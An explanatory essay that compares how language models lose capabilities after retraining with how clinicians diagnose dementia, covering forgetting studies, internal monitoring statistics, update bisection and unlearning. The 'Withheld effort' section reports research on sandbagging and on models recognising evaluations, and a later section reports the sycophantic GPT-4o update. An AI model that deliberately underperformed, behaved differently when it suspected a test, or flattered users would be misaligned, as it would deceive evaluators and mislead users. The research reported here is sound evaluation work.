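In August and early September 2025, users complained that Anthropic's Claude models had got worse. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the company traced the problem to three faults in the system that runs the models. One sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the third interfered with the step that picks out the most probable next tokens. Anthropic's public incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), lists the incident as resolved on 17 September.

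These faults damaged answers without changing any weights, and they affected only some requests. In the worst hour, the routing fault affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. If misrouted requests scored 30 points lower on some test, the average score in that hour would fall by 4.8 points. If the fault affected only 1% of requests, the average would fall by 0.3 points, which few tests could detect.

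A server fault resembles delirium because it can come and go. An evaluator can send the same questions many times and group the answers by time and server. A drop caused by new weights would appear on every server running them, while a fault in one group of servers would lower the score only there. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of hardware, so a test on only one could miss a fault on another.

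A comparable case occurred in 2026 with Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced a month of complaints to three changes that affected Claude Code and two related products. The company had fixed all three changes by 20 April. Developers who called the models directly did not have these problems, which suggested that the fault was in the products rather than in the model weights or the servers.

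One of the three changes limited how much the model wrote. According to InfoQ (2026), one user argued that the instruction to be brief made the model skip rereading its source material, and a workaround improved the results. Anthropic's internal tests had missed all three problems. A test that calls the model directly can't detect a bad instruction that only the product adds.

### Stored, but out of reach

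If the new checkpoint still does worse than the old one under identical conditions, the change in weights caused the drop. But the model may still have the ability in some form that the test doesn't bring out.

Doctors use cued recall to tell these two possibilities apart when testing memory. In a common version, the patient studies 16 words and picks out each one when given a hint, such as "Which one is a fruit?" for "grapes". This confirms that the patient paid attention. Later the patient recalls as many words as possible, and the doctor gives the hints again for the missing ones. If the hints bring most of them back, the patient had stored the words but had trouble retrieving them, which is common in depression. If the hints help little, the patient probably never stored the words properly, which is typical of Alzheimer's. Patients can sometimes guess a word from its hint, so the doctor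 also has to count wrong guesses.

In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) looked for facts that a language model had stored but could not use. They taught a small Qwen3 model twenty invented facts in sequence, starting each round of training from the weights produced by the previous one. One fact was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. They trained the model on either a single statement of each fact, repeated in two fixed formats, or 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, and consequences.

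The researchers then asked questions that had not appeared in the training, such as whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. After training on the twentieth fact, the model correctly answered 1% of questions about the first nineteen facts if it had trained on repeated statements and 46% if it had trained on varied examples. With a second set of invented facts, the figures were 2.9% and 36.8%.

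A further experiment found that the later training mattered most. The model learned one fact and then ten others, and the researchers varied how they taught each part:

| How the model learned the first fact | Accuracy on it after ten facts taught by repetition | Accuracy on it after ten facts taught with varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statements | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

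A developer investigating why a model lost an ability should therefore look first at the updates that came after the model learned it. Teaching the first fact more thoroughly did not protect it here.

To see whether any trace of the lost facts remained, O'Neill and colleagues measured how probable the model found a plain statement of each fact:

share kept = (log P now − log P before learning) ÷ (log P just after learning − log P before learning)

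In 54 cases from the repeated-statement runs, the model failed every question about a fact, yet the median share kept was 69%. About 69% of the wrong answers contained something from a later fact, much as a patient might recall a word from the wrong list. Both results suggest that the model had partly lost access to the old facts but still kept some trace of them.

But the measure is logarithmic, so 69% is less than it sounds. Suppose learning raises the log probability of a statement from −40 to −10, and later training lowers it to −19.3. The model has kept 69% of the rise, but it now assigns the statement a probability about 11,000 times lower than it did just after learning it.

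O'Neill and colleagues say they did not show the forgotten facts could be recovered. A model can also assign a statement a higher probability because the wording is familiar, even if it can't use the fact. Twenty rounds of training on short, strange statements might raise the probability of any such statement, so it would be useful to compare the forgotten facts with invented ones the model never learned.

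Repeating one sentence also moved the weights further than the same number of steps on varied examples, which may explain part of the gap between 1% and 46%. After the model was taught twenty facts with varied examples, its average score on 100 general tasks fell from 81.0% to 62.3%. Some of its failures on the old facts may therefore come from a general loss of ability rather than a problem specific to those facts.

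### Spurious forgetting

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a model on the life details of 100,000 invented people and taught it to answer questions about them. They then trained it on 20,000 new people. Within the first 150 of 62,500 training steps, its accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%, but the researchers were able to recover the answers.

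The researchers then took copies of the model at various points, briefly retrained each on questions about half of the original people, and tested it on the other half. The retraining never included the test answers, so a model that had lost them would have scored close to zero. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% in copies from the first 150 steps, and to 96% in copies from the end of training. The model still had the facts, but the new training had disrupted how it used them to answer questions. Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting.

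Their experiment on safety is less conclusive. Ten examples that taught a Llama 2 chat model to be absolutely obedient cut how often it refused harmful requests from 100% to zero, and training on ten refusals brought the rate back to about 99%. But refusing is simple, and ten examples might teach it to a model with no safety training. The researchers would need to try the same ten examples on such a model before treating the recovery as evidence that the old training had survived.

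A model sometimes recovers old answers without retraining on old material. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, taught invented facts to OLMo 2 1B, an open model with about a billion weights, and kept testing it on facts it already knew. Its recall of the known facts collapsed when it had learned almost none of the new ones, recovered as it learned them, and then slowly declined. An evaluator who tested only at the lowest point would have reported a severe loss, even though the model soon recovered most of its recall.

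When the new facts were about real products and their manufacturers, however, the old facts never came back on their own. Palit and colleagues attribute this to hints in the product names. The name of a car, for example, suggests a carmaker, so the model keeps relying on a general shift towards the new answers, which hides the old ones.

The researchers could still recover most of the old facts by removing the strongest single direction of change from each block of weights. Removing a random direction of the same size made no difference. The method can be used to check an updated model if its original checkpoint is available, but not to repair the model, because it also removes some of what the model has just learned. So far the researchers have tried it on only one ordinary language model.

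### Relearning

How quickly a model relearns something can also reveal what it kept. Hermann Ebbinghaus, a German psychologist, measured this in people in 1885 and called the effect savings. For models, the calculation needs a comparison model that never had the ability:

savings = (steps the comparison model needs − steps the updated model needs) ÷ steps the comparison model needs

*Lost but not erased* (Plantinga, Moore and colleagues, 2026) simulates how children adopted abroad forget their first language. The researchers trained speech recognition models on one language and then switched them to another. When a model switched from German to French, its accuracy on German fell to 25.9% within 4,000 updates. It scored about the same (25.4%) when the researchers scrambled the audio, so by this measure it had lost all its German.

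Yet it relearned German to a fixed level of accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than a model that had trained only on French. Most of that advantage came from its earlier German, since it also needed 12.8% fewer steps than a model that had switched from English to French. The rest might have come from knowing any second language.

Savings of 14% also mean that the model had to repeat most of the training. The advantage shrank most when the researchers replaced the earliest layers, which process raw sound before the model recognises speech sounds. The model had mainly kept an improved ability to process the sound of German, rather than knowledge of its words or grammar. Fast relearning is therefore evidence that some of an ability survived, but not that all of it did.

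Slow relearning doesn't prove that an ability has gone, either. Luo and colleagues retrained their small networks on grammar rules that the networks had stopped using, and relearning took longer the more the networks had been fine-tuned. This slowdown began while the networks could still interpret the rules, because further fine-tuning had made them less and less likely to use the rules, and retraining had to undo that. After the longest fine-tuning, the networks could no longer interpret the rules, and they took longer to relearn three of the four levels than a new network took to learn them. These relearning times come from a single run.

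### Withheld effort

A low score can also come from someone who isn't trying. Patients may be exhausted, or may stand to gain from a diagnosis, for example in a compensation claim. Clinicians check for low effort with performance validity tests, which seem hard but are easy for most people, even after a brain injury. In one common design, the patient looks at 50 drawings and then, from each of 50 pairs, picks the one they saw before.

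Guessing would give about 25 correct answers. A score of 17 or lower would happen by chance less than 2% of the time, so it suggests the patient recognised the right drawings and avoided them. A score that is low but above chance is harder to interpret, because people with moderate dementia may fail the test despite doing their best.

The same calculation works for a model. On 1,000 questions with four options each, guessing gives about 250 correct answers, and would give fewer than 200 less than once in 5,000 tests. But a marking program that shifted all the answer letters by one would also produce a very low score, so an evaluator should read the answers before suspecting the model.

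A model that imitated a weaker one would not score below chance. In December 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute published a study of ten ways to detect this kind of deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging. One team trained some models to underperform, and another tried to identify them. Prompts did not reliably bring out the hidden ability, but training on a single correct demonstration did. The same training sometimes raised the scores of honest models too, so a higher score after training did not prove sandbagging.

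*Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), the law firm CMS's summary of another AISI report, states that models could sometimes underperform when prompted to, but that there was no evidence yet that they did so spontaneously. A bad prompt or a server fault is therefore a more likely explanation for most low scores than withheld effort, and is also easier to check.

However, low scores are harder to interpret because models often suspect that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes tests in which an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Such suspicion can lower a score only if it changes what the model does.

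cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2, in which signs of such awareness inside the model were connected to a specific choice in 43% of transcripts. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 36%. cheema's complaint is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes behaviour, or in which direction. These audits examined conduct rather than ability, but the same problem could affect a comparison of two checkpoints. If the newer one recognises tests more often, its score could change even though its abilities have not. To check, an evaluator can give both checkpoints tasks taken from ordinary use, with nothing to mark them as a test, and see whether the newer one is still behind.

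## Signs that appear before test scores fall

By the time someone with Alzheimer's disease scores badly on a memory test, the disease has already destroyed many neurons, and no drug can bring them back. Cognitive reserve can keep a person's scores normal for years while the damage spreads. Doctors therefore also look for biomarkers, measurable signs of disease in the brain, blood or spinal fluid. The equivalent for a language model would be a measurement of the network's internals that changes before its test scores fall.

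### From amyloid to symptoms

In most patients the changes come in the same order. Clumps of amyloid appear first and can be seen on a PET scan, which uses a slightly radioactive tracer to show where a substance has collected. Tau tangles appear later. They usually start in the inner part of the temporal lobes, which is important for memory, and then spread through the cortex, the brain's outer layer. The brain then shrinks as neurons die, and symptoms follow.

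The evidence for this order resembles the reasoning behind the event-based model. Many healthy older people have amyloid but no tau in the cortex, while hardly anyone has a lot of tau there without amyloid. Jack, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *Revised criteria for diagnosis and staging of Alzheimer's disease*, turned the order into four biological stages, lettered A to D, which are separate from the numbered clinical stages. *Validating the Amyloid Cascade Through the Revised Criteria of Alzheimer's Association Workgroup* sets out how the two scales should line up in a typical patient:

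| Biological stage | What PET scans show | Usual clinical stage | Risk of dementia, compared with people who have neither protein |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Amyloid, no tau | 1 (no symptoms) | 1.5 times |
| B | Amyloid, and tau only in the inner temporal lobes | 2 (subtle changes) | 5.6 times |
| C | Amyloid, and a moderate amount of tau in the cortex | 3 (mild impairment) | 39.9 times (C and D together) |
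| D | Amyloid, and a large amount of tau in the cortex | 4 to 6 (dementia) | 39.9 times (C and D together) |

The risks are hazard ratios from a pooled analysis of people whose thinking was normal when they were scanned. Hazard ratios compare how quickly people in each group develop dementia.

These stages don't include brain shrinkage because other diseases cause it too. Jack and colleagues describe an 89-year-old man who had been taking medicine for Alzheimer's. His scans showed amyloid and a badly shrunken hippocampus, but too little tau to explain the shrinkage. He probably also had LATE, a disease of old age that doctors can mistake for Alzheimer's.

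### Blood tests

PET scans are expensive, and taking spinal fluid requires a needle in the back. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared the first blood test for Alzheimer's in May 2025, according to Rutgers Brain Health Institute's *FDA Clears Fourth New Blood Test to Diagnose Alzheimer’s* (2026). That test measures p-tau217, a form of tau that becomes abnormal at about the same time as an amyloid scan, and compares its level with that of amyloid in the blood. The FDA cleared the fourth test on 24 August 2026, for patients with signs or symptoms of impairment, according to the Alzheimer’s Association (2026).

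That fourth test, made by Roche, measures only p-tau217. Psychiatric News' *FDA Clears Two New Blood Tests to Detect Alzheimer’s in Adults* (2026) reports that in a study of 2,148 people, the test agreed with PET scans for 88% of those with cognitive impairment and 91% of those without. The 2024 criteria ask for at least 90% accuracy in the people a test is meant for, so 88% is slightly too low. But the criteria also accept a blood test that performs as well as the approved spinal-fluid tests, which detect 85% to 88% of people with a positive scan and correctly rule out 93% to 94% of the rest.

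Even when a test is equally accurate in two groups, a positive result is less reliable in the group where fewer people have the condition. Suppose a test gives the right result for 90% of people with amyloid and 90% of people without it. Among 1,000 patients at a memory clinic, 600 of them with amyloid, it gives 540 correct positives and 40 false ones, so 93% of the positives are right. Among 1,000 healthy people, 200 of them with amyloid, it gives 180 correct positives and 80 false ones, so only 69% are right.

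Poor kidney function, a head injury or a cardiac arrest can also distort some results. Jack and colleagues suggest using two cut-offs instead of one and doing more tests when a result falls between them. An accurate blood test can show that someone has reached at least stage A, but it can't yet show which of the four stages they are in.

### Whether amyloid alone is a disease

Under the 2024 criteria, one abnormal result on an accurate test is enough to diagnose Alzheimer's disease, even in someone with no symptoms. The International Working Group, a rival panel of dementia specialists, disagrees. Its 2024 paper, *Alzheimer Disease as a Clinical-Biological Construct* (Dubois, Villain and colleagues), argues that most healthy people with a positive biomarker will not develop symptoms any time soon, and many never will.

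Dubois and colleagues cite an estimate that a 65-year-old man with amyloid has a 21.9% chance of developing Alzheimer's dementia in his lifetime, compared with about 13% for a similar man without it. In another study, only 17% of healthy people with amyloid alone progressed to mild cognitive impairment within six years. Dubois and colleagues would tell such people they are at risk and reserve the term "presymptomatic Alzheimer's disease" for those who are almost certain to develop symptoms. That group includes people with certain inherited mutations and healthy people who have both amyloid and tau in the cortex.

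Jack and colleagues reply that the disease would cause symptoms in people who lived long enough, but that many die of something else first. Their best evidence is Down syndrome, in which the body makes too much amyloid from birth. Nearly everyone with the syndrome has the brain changes of Alzheimer's by their mid-40s. Symptoms begin in the mid-50s on average, early enough that fewer people die of other causes first, and one study put the lifetime risk of dementia at 95%. Dubois and colleagues accept this for Down syndrome but say that ordinary Alzheimer's has no such predictable course.

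In *Alzheimer's Disease Begins Years Before Symptoms*, Sperling (2026) argues that waiting until symptoms are certain could mean treating people too late, and that doctors already diagnose cancer, diabetes and heart disease before patients feel ill. Speaking for the Alzheimer's Association's panel, Sperling acknowledges that some people with abnormal biomarkers will never become impaired, but says that more than half of healthy people with high levels of both amyloid and tau progress to impairment or dementia within five years.

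Both panels advise against testing healthy people outside research and regard tau in the cortex as a much worse sign than amyloid alone. Villain (2025), in *Disentangling risk of progression and clinical trajectories in preclinical AD*, puts the chance of progression at 5% to 31% with amyloid alone and calls it nearly certain with both amyloid and cortical tau. The panels disagree mainly about what to call the people in between, and still did in June 2026, when Terman (2026) compared their positions in *Biomarkers, diagnosis, and the meaning of disease*.

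The Working Group has the better case on forecasting. Amyloid alone isn't a strong predictor of what will happen to a 65-year-old man in the years he is likely to have left. Whether it should decide treatment is a separate question. Redacción Médica's *El alzhéimer cambia de paradigma y prepara el terreno para su tratamiento* (2026) reports that the TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 3 trial was still investigating in September 2026 whether finding the disease before symptoms appear makes it possible to delay them.

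Removing a sign such as amyloid may not help the patient, either. Dubois and colleagues point out that a high dose of the drug gantenerumab had no clinical benefit, even though it cleared amyloid about as well as aducanumab, which regulators had approved.

### What an early sign has to do

A useful early sign must change before performance falls, move in a known direction so that people know which readings are bad, and raise few false alarms.

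Amyloid builds up more than a decade before clear impairment, and higher levels accompany more advanced disease. But as a warning of dementia, it gives many false alarms. Tau in the cortex gives fewer false alarms but less notice, so a doctor has to trade early warning against reliability.

A developer can measure the inside of a model exactly, as often as necessary and without harming it. Useful signs may exist, since the strongest channels in Zhang and colleagues' edited model were already changing direction while its test scores held steady. To use a pattern found after a collapse as an alarm, researchers would have to set a threshold in advance and count how often harmless updates cross it.

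Held-out loss, a language model's average error in predicting text kept out of its training, is an easily measured alternative to internal signs of decline. If it reveals the same decline just as early, there is little reason to examine the model's internals.

### Counting the directions a model uses

One popular internal measurement is effective rank. Each layer of a model represents a token as a list of numbers, which is a point in a space with one dimension per number. The points for thousands of tokens may spread evenly in every direction or lie mostly along a few. Effective rank estimates how many directions the points spread along substantially.

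Let λᵢ be the variance of the points along direction i, meaning how widely they spread along it. Then:

qᵢ = λᵢ ÷ (sum of all the λ's)

effective rank = exp(−Σ qᵢ × log qᵢ)

If four directions each have a quarter of the variance, the effective rank is 4. If one direction has 97% and the other three have 1% each, the effective rank is 1.18, because the points lie almost on a line.

RankMe, a related statistic, applies the same formula to singular values instead of variances. Singular values behave more like standard deviations, and taking square roots makes one large direction less dominant, so the 97% split gives 2.2 instead of 1.18 (if the points are centred on their average). Researchers developed RankMe for image-recognition networks, where damaged networks tend to squeeze their points into fewer directions. Studies of networks that have lost the ability to learn new tasks also link falling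 rank with damage. A developer who relied on this work would treat a fall in rank as the warning sign.

*When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade*, a 2026 workshop paper, tests that assumption on Qwen3-0.6B, an open language model with about 600 million weights. The choice of statistic mattered a great deal even before the model was damaged. In one middle layer, a single direction accounted for 99.5% of the variance. The effective rank was 1.06 out of a possible 1,024, so it had almost no room to fall, like the score of a patient who already gets nearly every question wrong. RankMe on the same layer was 120. Rescaling every token's vector to the same length raised the effective rank to 309, and the researcher used this rescaling for the rest of the study.

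### Rank that rose with the damage

The researcher trained the model for 1,000 steps in four ways. Healthy training used a varied set of instructions and answers. One harmful version used a learning rate 15 times as high, and another repeated the same eight examples over and over. The last used only questions about a supplied passage. Each kind of training ran three times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine chance details such as the order of the examples. These are the averages at the end:

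| Training | Held-out loss | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 2.53 | 175 |
| Learning rate 15 times as high | 3.15 | 183 |
| Eight examples repeated | 4.43 | 329 |
| Questions about a passage only | 2.59 | 179 |

Repeating eight examples in training raised the model's held-out loss by 75% and its perplexity from about 13 to 84. But its effective rank nearly doubled, and RankMe also rose. A developer who treated falling rank as the warning sign would have judged the most damaged model to be the healthiest.

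The total variance grew, but the strongest direction's share of it fell from about 13% to 9%, while the share spread across many weak directions rose. The paper does not explain why overtraining on a few examples has this effect.

Reversing the rule would not fix the monitor, because the direction of change depends on both the kind of damage and the exact formula. With the high learning rate, the version of RankMe that subtracts the average fell. When the researcher repeated this damage in a later experiment, the original version, which does not subtract the average, rose in two of the three runs. The small rise in effective rank in the table was within the variation between seeds.

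The average similarity between the lists for different tokens fell in all three altered kinds of training, and it was the only statistic that moved the same way each time. But a large movement in it is a poor guide to how much harm an update has done. It separated the passage-only models from the healthy ones by 7.5 standard deviations and the high-learning-rate models by 7.8. The passage-only models' loss was only 2% worse than the healthy models', which the researcher considered too little to call damage, while the high-learning-rate models' loss was 25% worse.

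### Held-out loss gave the faster warning

The researcher ran a second experiment to test whether internal statistics could give an early warning. Three copies of the model, each with a different seed, trained normally for 300 steps. Each copy was then split into four branches that trained for another 600 steps. One branch was left undamaged, and the other three got either the high learning rate, the eight repeated examples, or mathematics problems at eight times the usual rate. This made nine trials with damage and three without.

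Every ten steps, the researcher measured the held-out loss and five internal statistics, and used the cumulative-sum (CUSUM) rule to watch each statistic for rises and falls. The researcher set each copy's alarm thresholds using only the healthy branches of the other two copies, because a threshold set high enough to avoid false alarms on certain runs will always produce none when tested on those same runs.

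The internal alarm went off in all nine damaged branches, 10 to 60 steps after the split. It went off earlier than the held-out loss alarm in only one branch, by a single ten-step interval, at the same time in two, and later in six. It also gave false alarms in all three healthy branches, after 60, 450 and 460 steps, while the held-out loss gave none.

The false alarms arose largely because healthy models differ. RankMe was about 814 in one healthy copy and 813 in the other two. That gap is tiny, but it is larger than the usual variation within a copy. Comparing each branch with its own starting point, as clinicians do with patients, removed the false alarm in one branch but not in the other two. The researcher tried this only after seeing the first results.

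Using ten checks made false alarms more likely. To keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%, each check could raise a false alarm in only one healthy run in 200, and two runs are too few to establish a rate that low. In a simulation with 12 statistics of pure noise, thresholds that gave no false alarms on two series gave at least one on 98.5% of new series. An evaluator who wants to use internal statistics will need many healthy updates to set the thresholds, but most developers have few updates that they know to be harmless.

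The internal statistics were more useful for diagnosis. With the repeated examples, RankMe's upward alarm went off within 30 steps, and its downward alarm never did. With the other two kinds of damage, the downward alarm usually came first. A developer whose loss had risen could use the direction of the first alarm as a clue to what had gone wrong in training.

The mathematics branches are the closest to an ordinary update. Their loss on new mathematics problems improved from 1.40 to 1.10, while their loss on the original kind of text worsened from 2.58 to 2.98. The held-out loss crossed its alarm level after ten steps but took 190 to 220 steps to rise 0.30 above the healthy branch, so the alarm gave early warning of the larger increase.

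Held-out loss may also give warning before test scores fall, because a model can assign less probability to a right answer long before it switches to a wrong one. The study did not check this, since it included no tests of ability. Held-out loss measures performance only on the kind of text in the sample, so a developer who wants early warning about Portuguese has to keep a sample of Portuguese. The developer also has to check any rise in loss with a test of ability, since loss can rise when only the model's style has changed.

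All of these results come from one small model, and the rise in rank comes from one extreme kind of training. Larger models might behave differently. The damage also happened quickly, which left little time for an early sign to appear. Internal statistics might give more warning if capability declined over 20 monthly updates. The paper notes that the evaluation of another proposed warning signal, the Collapse Index, tracked the signal over time but did not test a calibrated rule for when to stop training. For now, a developer with suitable text should monitor held-out loss first.

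### What relatives notice

Families often notice dementia while test scores are still normal. Under the 2024 criteria, a person with abnormal biomarkers can be classed as clinical stage 2 based on their own report of decline, and at stage 3 an observer's report can serve as evidence that the person has got worse.

The Informant Questionnaire on Cognitive Decline in the Elderly (IQCODE) collects such observations in a standard form. A relative or friend rates how the person has changed over the past ten years in 26 everyday situations, such as handling money for shopping or finding things that someone has put in a different place. Answers run from 1 (much improved) through 3 (not much change) to 5 (much worse), and the score is their average. If a daughter rates 13 situations as 4 (a bit worse) and the other 13 as 3, her father scores 3.5. Published cut-offs for likely dementia range from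 3.3 to 3.6 in the general population and from 3.4 to 4.0 among patients, so some clinics would follow up that score and others would not.

Because the questions are about change, the questionnaire score has almost no correlation with education or earlier intelligence. A retired professor can lose a good deal of ability and still score 28 out of 30 on the MMSE, while someone who left school at 12 may never have scored above 24. The questionnaire can detect the professor's decline without wrongly suggesting that the other person has declined. It also works when the patient is too ill to take a test.

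Relatives' reports can be inaccurate, however. A husband who has gradually taken over the bills may not realise that his wife can no longer pay them, while a son who visits twice a year notices at once. Relatives may overstate the decline if they are worried or exhausted, or understate it if they dread the diagnosis. Few people remember accurately what a parent could do ten years ago. Doctors often combine the questionnaire with a direct test because the two go wrong for different reasons.

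### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Developers also have informants among their testers and users. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update four days later. This was drift rather than a loss of capability, since nothing suggests the model had become unable to disagree.

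OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update's automated test results generally looked good, but none of the tests required before release measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their concerns against the favourable results and decided to release the update, a decision it later called wrong. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was giving the automated tests and user trials more weight than the testers' judgment.

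The user trial was also a kind of informant report, but users should have been asked whether the model had become a worse adviser than it was a month ago. Instead, they gave answers a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or chose between two answers, which shows what they liked at that moment. Someone who has just been told that their business plan is brilliant will probably give the answer a thumbs-up.

OpenAI had also added the same kind of rating, thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, to the reward signals used to train the update, and believes this probably made the sycophancy worse. Using such ratings again to judge the result is a little like testing a model on leaked questions, since training had already pushed it towards answers that get good ratings. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes Joanne Jang, then OpenAI's head of model behaviour, as saying that the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when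 it used the feedback.

Several other changes in the same update, including ones related to memory and fresher data, had each looked beneficial alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have contributed to the problem, an effect that testing each change separately would not have revealed.

The testers' unease seems justified in hindsight, but OpenAI does not say how often testers had felt the same about updates that turned out to be fine. If they feel uneasy about every second release, their warning is weak evidence of a problem. Some were more concerned about tone and style than about flattery, and people who know they are using a new version expect to find differences.

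OpenAI has since said it will test for sycophancy before each release and will block a release over behaviour problems, even when the only evidence is people's impressions. That makes it more important to know how reliable those impressions are. A developer could give 20 testers the old and new versions without labels and ask which one is worse. If there were no real difference, 15 or more would call the new version worse only about 2% of the time. Other testers should get two copies of the same version, to show how often people report a change that isn't there.

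### Asking users about change

Ordinary users see far more of a model than any tester does, and their complaints led Anthropic to real faults in 2025. But complaints are a poor measure of how much a model has changed. Satisfied users seldom write in, and a news story about a model getting worse can prompt others to blame it for mistakes it always made. Users also give a model harder work as they come to trust it, so it may fail more often without having changed. Complaints can also understate a decline, because experienced users learn to rephrase requests that no longer work, much as the husband takes over the bills, and may hardly notice they are doing it.

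A questionnaire modelled on the IQCODE could reduce some of these problems. A developer would ask regular users about particular jobs, using the IQCODE's scale from 1 to 5. For example, it could ask whether they correct translations from Portuguese more or less often than three months ago. The developer would need to report the answers for each job separately, because an average over all users would hide a decline noticed by one office in Lisbon if hundreds of other offices were satisfied.

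The developer could also leave some users on the old version without telling anyone who has which, which is impossible with patients. Suppose users of the new version give translation an average rating of 3.5, which looks like a clear decline, and users of the old version give it 3.4. The update then accounts for about 0.1 points of the apparent decline, and most of it comes from users' expectations or their work.

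## What differs when the decline comes from deliberate retraining

Unlike Alzheimer's disease, retraining is deliberate, and the developer can look up what went into each update. Causes are therefore easier to find than in a clinic, and restoring an old checkpoint reverses a loss completely. However, developers want some of the losses, and the company that causes them usually runs the tests too.

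### Tracing a loss to one update

Suppose the insurance company's model fell from 96 to 41 at translating Portuguese over 16 updates instead of six, and the company kept a checkpoint after each one. It can look for the cause by bisection, a method programmers use to find the change that broke a program. It tests the checkpoint in the middle, keeps the half of the series in which the score fell, and repeats:

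| Test | Checkpoint | Score | Remaining suspects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | After update 8 | 95 | Updates 9 to 16 |
| 2 | After update 12 | 42 | Updates 9 to 12 |
| 3 | After update 10 | 96 | Updates 11 and 12 |
| 4 | After update 11 | 41 | Update 11 |

Each test halves the number of suspect updates, so searching 16 updates takes four tests and searching 1,000 takes ten. If the company also saved checkpoints during update 11, it can search those the same way and narrow the cause to a small part of the training data.

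Four tests can identify the update that caused the loss only if the loss persists once it appears. If update 3 damaged translation, update 6 restored it and update 11 damaged it again, the search would find update 11 and miss update 3.

The search fails when the loss is gradual. Suppose the score falls from 80 to 70 in 16 equal steps of about 0.6 points. The search needs a rule for what counts as a bad score. If a bad score is one at least three points below the original, the search will identify update 5 as the cause. If the rule is six points, it will identify update 10. Neither update did more harm than the other 15, and chance errors near the cut-off could make the search identify a different one. The company would do better to test all 17 versions on the same questions and plot the scores, which would show whether they fell suddenly or gradually.

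Even when update 11 seems clearly responsible, earlier updates may have contributed. Reserve could have hidden their damage, and update 11 may have been no more harmful than they were. The company can check by applying update 11 to the original checkpoint. If the model can still translate afterwards, the earlier updates contributed. The company cannot remove update 11 and keep the rest, because each later update started from the weights that the previous one left. It has to return to the checkpoint after update 10 and redo the last five updates.

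### Decline that stops when the training stops

A patient who lost three MMSE points this year will probably lose more next year, whatever the doctor does. If a model lost three points over six updates, the developer can prevent further loss by not updating it again. If the next update uses a different training recipe, the past rate of loss doesn't predict its effect.

The test schedule should therefore follow the updates, with regular checks on the live product in between to catch server faults and bad instructions.

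Even identical updates may do more harm as a model fills up. *Forgetting in Language Models* cites estimates that a language model can store only about two to four bits per weight. The researchers trained small models on English and then on Spanish, with a penalty for changing their earlier predictions. A model pre-trained on 20 tokens per weight could improve its Spanish without losing English. One pre-trained on 17,000 tokens per weight had little room left and could improve its Spanish only by losing English. These were separate models, so the experiment doesn't show one model forgetting faster with each update. But it gives reason to expect that a small model could lose more in its thirtieth update than its first five would suggest.

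Stopping has its own cost. A frozen insurance model keeps its Portuguese but never learns about a new law.

### Losses that someone wanted

Developers sometimes retrain a model knowing that it will lose some abilities. They may use unlearning to remove knowledge that could help someone build a weapon, or specialise a model for one job and accept that it gets worse at others. If the monitoring scheme treated these losses as decline, it would raise an alarm whenever such an update worked.

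The developer can avoid this by declaring, before the update, how far each score may fall. Only a fall beyond that point counts as decline:

unplanned loss = lowest permitted score − score after the update (or zero, if the score is higher than that)

Here is an invented example for a chatbot that is meant to lose hazardous knowledge about viruses, with 1,000 four-option questions on each subject:

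| Ability | Before | Lowest permitted score | After | Unplanned loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous virology | 62 | 25 (guessing) | 31 | 0 |
| Medical virology | 78 | 75 | 70 | 5 |
| Chemistry | 74 | 74 | 73 | 1 |
| Portuguese | 88 | 88 | 84 | 4 |

The average has fallen by 11 points, mostly because of the intended loss. The one-point drop in chemistry could be chance. The developer should investigate the other two drops, in medical virology and Portuguese.

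The developer has to fix the permitted scores before training starts, because afterwards it could describe any loss as intended. For the hazardous knowledge, the alarm also has to trigger when scores rise after a later update, since a rise would mean that the knowledge was coming back. Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, found that after a standard form of unlearning, just 30 steps of training on hazardous text restored half of what the model had lost.

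### Damage to neighbouring knowledge

Medical virology is the kind of subject most at risk, because it shares vocabulary and internal features with the hazardous kind. Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PreUnlearn*, measured how far such damage spreads. They made Llama 3.1 8B unlearn sets of Wikipedia passages by gradient ascent, a crude method that trains a model to predict the chosen text worse, and then asked it multiple-choice questions:

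| Questions about | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Perplexity multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| The passages to forget | 61.4% | 52.1% | 4.97 |
| Other passages on the same topic | 57.9% | 54.3% | 3.49 |
| Unrelated topics | 59.0% | 56.2% | 2.31 |

The damage shrinks with distance from the target text but doesn't disappear. The model lost nearly three points on everything else, yet it could still answer most of the questions about the text it was supposed to forget. Two gentler methods raised perplexity much less but also had less effect on the target.

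Su and colleagues then tried to predict the damage before any unlearning took place. They expressed it as a ratio:

damage ratio = log(rise in perplexity on other text) ÷ log(rise in perplexity on the target text)

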